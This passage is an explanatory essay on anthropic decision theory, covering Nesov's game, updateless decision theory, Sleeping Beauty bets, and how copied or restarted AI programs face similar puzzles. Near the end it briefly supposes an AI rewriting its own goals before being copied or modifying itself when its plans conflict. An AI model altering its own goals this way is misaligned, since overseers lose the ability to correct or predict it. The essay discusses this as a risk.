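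If that is right, survival has a probability of one from the player's point of view, so P(W|S) = P(W). But the argument covers only deaths that leave no interval in which a doomed person is still conscious. It would cover the decay of empty space into a lower-energy state, but it might not cover a black hole. In the 2008 thread, Alexei Turchin mentioned estimates that a black hole could take 27 years to consume the Earth. People would be alive throughout that time in branches where the collider had worked, so living observers would be no more likely to see the collider fail than if it were safe.

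Turchin and Miller (2025) consider someone who believes in quantum immortality and also thinks artificial intelligence will probably destroy humanity. They ask what this person should think is the most likely reason for their own survival, and conclude that holding both beliefs means rejecting simple Bayesian reasoning or going beyond it.

Quantum immortality also weakens the case for quitting Nesov's game. One commenter pointed out that if you ignore the branches in which you die, you can play or leave as you please. Even a player who is now 80% sure that the gun is loaded expects to survive whether they play or leave.

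## Choosing a policy in advance: the updateless answer and AI agents

Nesov asked what the player should do because he thought that some situations have a best strategy even when no assignment of probabilities makes sense. He doesn't explain in his essay how to find that strategy, but several commenters used updateless decision theory (UDT). A policy is a plan that assigns an action to everything you might observe. Under UDT, you find the policy that is best according to your beliefs before you observe anything, and then follow it whatever you see. According to LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai invented the theory, and under the standard alternatives you choose the best action at each moment, using your beliefs at that moment.

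If there is only one history, the player should keep tossing under both approaches. A plan to quit after 1,000 heads matters only if those heads come up, and quitting is then riskier than tossing again.

The approaches disagree about the counterfactual mugging, another of Nesov's puzzles. *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* describes a version in which a reliable predictor named Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It lands heads, and you must choose between H, which makes Omega build an AI that benefits everyone, and T, which makes it destroy the world. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have built the AI only if it had predicted that you would choose T after heads. Someone who updates on seeing heads chooses H. But before the toss, a policy of choosing H gives the world a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival, while a policy of choosing T gives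 it a 999 in 1,000 chance. UDT therefore recommends T, even after you see heads.

### Two policies for 1,000 heads

Suppose again that many-worlds is true, that a digit of pi decides whether the gun is loaded, and that the player tosses a quantum coin. A commenter on *No Anthropic Evidence*, probably Wei Dai, compared never quitting (policy A) with quitting after 1,000 heads (policy B). Every copy of the player follows the same policy.

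With an empty gun, everyone survives under A. Under B, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the copies reach 1,000 heads and quit, and three quarters of them die. With a loaded gun, practically nobody survives a long game under A, but a quarter of those who reach 1,000 heads survive under B. If the value of an outcome is proportional to the share of copies that survive, B loses ½ × ¾ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ relative to A in the empty-gun case and gains ½ × ¼ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in the loaded-gun case. Policy A is therefore better by 2⁻¹⁰⁰².

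The commenter thought someone might still reasonably prefer B, because the copies it saves live in a world with very few survivors. The commenter compared this to investing, where a 20% chance of losing $100 can be better than a 10% chance if the 10% falls in exactly the cases where you are already poorest. Similarly, a 75% risk of death for each copy independently may be preferable to a 50% risk that all the copies die together.

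Another comment, apparently by Benja Fallenstein, describes a player who values surviving copies logarithmically, so that losing half of the remaining copies is equally bad however many remain. Let *a* be the share of copies that survives with an empty gun and *b* the share that survives with a loaded one. A policy's expected value is ½ log *a* + ½ log *b*, or ½ log(*ab*), so the best policy maximizes *ab*.

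| Policy | Survivors, empty gun | Survivors, loaded gun | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 = 0.063 |
| Quit after one heads | 5/8 | 1/8 | 5/64 = 0.078 |
| Quit after two heads | 13/16 | 1/16 | 13/256 = 0.051 |
| Never quit in *N* rounds | 1 | 2⁻ᴺ | 2⁻ᴺ |

In the second row, half the copies toss tails, which is harmless if the gun is empty. The other half toss heads and quit, and a quarter of them survive, which adds 1/8. Waiting for more than two heads makes the product smaller still. Never quitting is best in games of up to three rounds, but quitting after one heads is best in longer games. In a ten-round game, this policy kills three eighths of the copies if the gun is empty, but if the gun is loaded, it leaves 128 times as many survivors as playing to the end.

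One reader objected that quitting after the first heads gives a 62.5% risk of death, compared with 50% for never quitting, and that taking a logarithm can't change which of two numbers is larger. Both percentages are right, but they are averages over the loaded and the empty gun, so the reader was averaging before taking the logarithm. That order is correct if a quantum coin decides whether the gun is loaded, because the surviving share is then a single known number, and Fallenstein agreed that nobody should quit in that case. If a digit of pi decides, there are two possible shares and the player doesn't know which is the real one, so they have to take the logarithm of each before averaging. Fallenstein's answer is therefore right for a player with these values.

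The reader also complained that the term for the loaded gun dominates the formula. It does, and this is a reason to doubt that many people have logarithmic values. Such values make the loss of the last surviving copy infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. But a less extreme preference also favours quitting. If value is proportional to the square root of the surviving share, the best policy in a long game is to quit after two heads.

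An SSA reasoner whose reference class contains all living players also quits after two heads, but for a different reason.

| Player in a long game | Probability of a loaded gun after two heads | When to quit |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 | Never |
| SSA, all living players | 4/5 | After two heads |
| UDT, value proportional to survivors | 1/2 at the start, no update needed | Never |
| UDT, square-root value | 1/2 at the start, no update needed | After two heads |
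| UDT, logarithmic value | 1/2 at the start, no update needed | After one heads |

A player can therefore want to quit because they dislike the prospect of all their copies dying together, without believing that the heads are evidence about the gun. Before the game starts, the player with square-root values already plans to quit after two heads. The SSA player in the table wants to minimise the risk of death, and at the start can see that quitting after two heads raises it from 50% to 56%, so this player would pay to be prevented from quitting later.

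### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) extended this approach to anthropic problems in general. He describes his anthropic decision theory (ADT) as the anthropic version of UDT. The only probabilities it uses are those an outsider would assign, which it combines with the agents' values and the links between their decisions.

His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of the day and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell which awakening she is in. SSA gives tails a probability of 1/2. SIA gives it 2/3, because tails produces two of the three possible awakenings.

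Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can pay £*x* for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. She will make the same choice every time, since nothing distinguishes one awakening from another. If she cares about the total winnings, tails counts twice, and the expected gain from a policy of buying is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

so she should buy at any price below 67p. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, it is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, and she should buy only below 50p. The first Beauty bets as if she accepted SIA and the second as if she accepted SSA, although they agree about the coin and the experiment.

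Selfish people can arrive at either price. Armstrong considers a variant in which the experimenters create one person after heads and two identical people after tails. Someone who cares only about this particular body pays up to 67p, because after heads that body might never have existed. Someone who also identifies with whichever person exists after heads pays up to 50p.

If Beauty averages over one bystander as well as her own awakenings, her limit rises from 50p to 57p, and with ten bystanders it is 65p. SSA has a similar problem because its answers depend on the reference class, which is why adding a guard to the room changed the player's probability that the gun was loaded. ADT's answers depend instead on whose welfare you care about.

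For agents that are not identical, Armstrong relies on "self-confirming linkings". A linking is a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents can make, and it is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. For example, "We will both choose the same" is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make the same choice. An ADT agent accepts such a linking with any other agent that would also accept it.

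### The green and red rooms

Updating can also reverse a plan that was best beforehand. In a problem Yudkowsky posed in 2009, an unknown binary digit of pi serves as a coin, and an experimenter makes 20 copies of you. If the coin is heads, the experimenter puts 18 copies in green rooms and 2 in red. If it is tails, 2 are in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room, and does it only if they all say yes. You care equally about all the copies.

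Saying yes gains $12 in total if the coin is heads (18 − 6) and loses $52 if it is tails (2 − 54). Before the experiment, the expected result is ½ × 12 − ½ × 52, a loss of $20, so you want your copies to refuse. You then wake up in a green room, which makes heads 90% likely. The expected result is now 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52, a gain of $5.60, so you say yes.

Yudkowsky at first took this as an argument against updating on anthropic evidence, since any agent that did so would want to modify itself to stop updating. But in *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, the commenter Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with 20 ordinary people who each draw a marble from a bucket. The bucket holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red or 2 green and 18 red, and everyone who draws green has to answer the question. The payoffs are the same, and the same reversal occurs. Yudkowsky called this an extremely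 good point, because anybody who draws a green marble should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. If the reversal were a reason not to update on one's own existence, it would also be a reason not to update on the color of the marble one draws.

For the person in the green room, heads is nine times as likely as tails because nine times as many people are in green rooms after heads. The mistake is to combine that 90% with the whole gain or loss, as if one person's yes brought it about, when it takes 18 people to do so after heads and 2 after tails. Bostrom suggested dividing the responsibility, so that each person is responsible for 1/18 of the gain or 1/2 of the loss. Yudkowsky didn't like the suggestion, but it exactly cancels the factor of nine. The expected value of saying yes is then 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2, or −$2, so the answer is again to refuse.

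In Nesov's game, a run of heads is equally common with either gun, so there is nothing to cancel. A player who updates by ordinary conditioning and values each copy equally therefore keeps to the original plan.

### The case for updating anyway

Sleeping Beauty faces the same risk of double counting. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the action you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. A Beauty who accepts both SIA and EDT gives tails a probability of 2/3, and also reasons that if she buys the coupon now, she will buy it at both awakenings. She will therefore pay up to 80p, although on Sunday she would have expected to lose money at any price above 67p.

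*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes how someone can exploit this with a pair of bets, shown here in whole dollars. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each awakening, she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Each looks favourable when offered, with an expected gain of $1.50 for the first and about $1.67 for the second. But if she takes them all, she loses $2 however the coin lands.

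Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the essay, does not think this shows that Beauty's beliefs are wrong. If she can make a binding commitment on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, because she has nothing to update on yet and can foresee the loss. If she can't, she no longer has Sunday's choice between plans when she wakes up. She now has good reason to think the coin landed tails, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to give weight to a world she believes probably doesn't exist. He likewise thinks that someone facing the counterfactual mugging should commit beforehand if they can, but shouldn't act as if they had committed when they hadn't.

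He also argues that refusing to update doesn't guarantee good plans. Suppose ten people close their eyes, and a coin decides whether one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket (heads) or all ten do (tails). Anyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $6 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A selfish person who finds a red jacket but doesn't update on it expects to gain $2.50. Before the coin toss, though, a policy of accepting has an expected loss of 20 cents, because this person has a 1 in 20 chance of winning and a 1 in 2 chance of losing. Someone who updates on the jacket considers tails ten times as likely as heads and correctly declines the bet. The example shows a problem with refusing to update while still choosing one action at a time. UDT avoids the loss because it compares whole policies.

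DiGiovanni's broader objection is that beliefs shouldn't depend on values. Whether the gun is loaded is a question of fact, and it seems odd to adjust your confidence according to how much you care about your copies. Defenders of UDT can reply that they adjust only their actions, and they accept that their theory turns anthropic puzzles into ethical ones. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know how likely a hypothesis is. That matters little in Nesov's game, where ordinary conditioning already gives 1/2, but it matters more for the doomsday argument. Armstrong concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants, but someone who thinks that being an early human is itself evidence will feel that he hasn't addressed their question.

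### Programs with copies and erased memories

An operator can copy a program, restart it from a saved state or delete its records, whereas people have to imagine being duplicated or losing a day's memory. Wei Dai had such programs in mind from the beginning. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has to choose an output and has access to its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and observations. Two runs with the same code and data, and no source of randomness, must produce the same output, so any choice is a choice for both.

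Restarting a program can recreate the Sleeping Beauty problem. Suppose an operator flips a fair coin, runs a program from the same saved state once after heads and twice after tails, and each time asks it for the probability of tails. If the operator penalises the squared error of every answer, the best answer is 2/3. If the operator averages the penalties within each experiment, the best answer is 1/2. A developer who wants a particular answer therefore has to specify how the scoring treats repeated runs.

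Missing records can also affect what an AI agent should believe. An operator could make 1,024 copies of a program, each of which simulates ten independent coin tosses, with a hidden setting that determines whether the operator deletes every copy that gets any tails. A surviving copy that has lost its log is in the same position as the player who slept through the tosses. If it counts its own survival as evidence, it should be far more confident that the setting is off than a copy that can still read its ten heads. What the copies should do about the setting depends on whether value grows in proportion to the number of survivors, so that 1,024 copies are worth 1,024 times as much as one, or only logarithmically.

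A commenter on *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* pointed out that if you copy a UDT agent, both copies care about the first copy to the same degree, whereas two copies of a selfish person would each favour themselves. A program whose goals refer to "me" may therefore compete with its copies, and it may have reason to rewrite those goals before it is copied.

*Updateless Decision Theory* warns that an AI whose plans and later choices conflict has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. The timing of the change also matters. DiGiovanni thinks that an agent that decides to become updateless should keep the beliefs it has at that moment. In the many-worlds version of Nesov's game, an SSA program that values survivors in proportion to their number will never quit if it becomes updateless before the first toss. If it waits until it has seen two heads, it will fix its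 probability of a loaded gun at 80% and quit.
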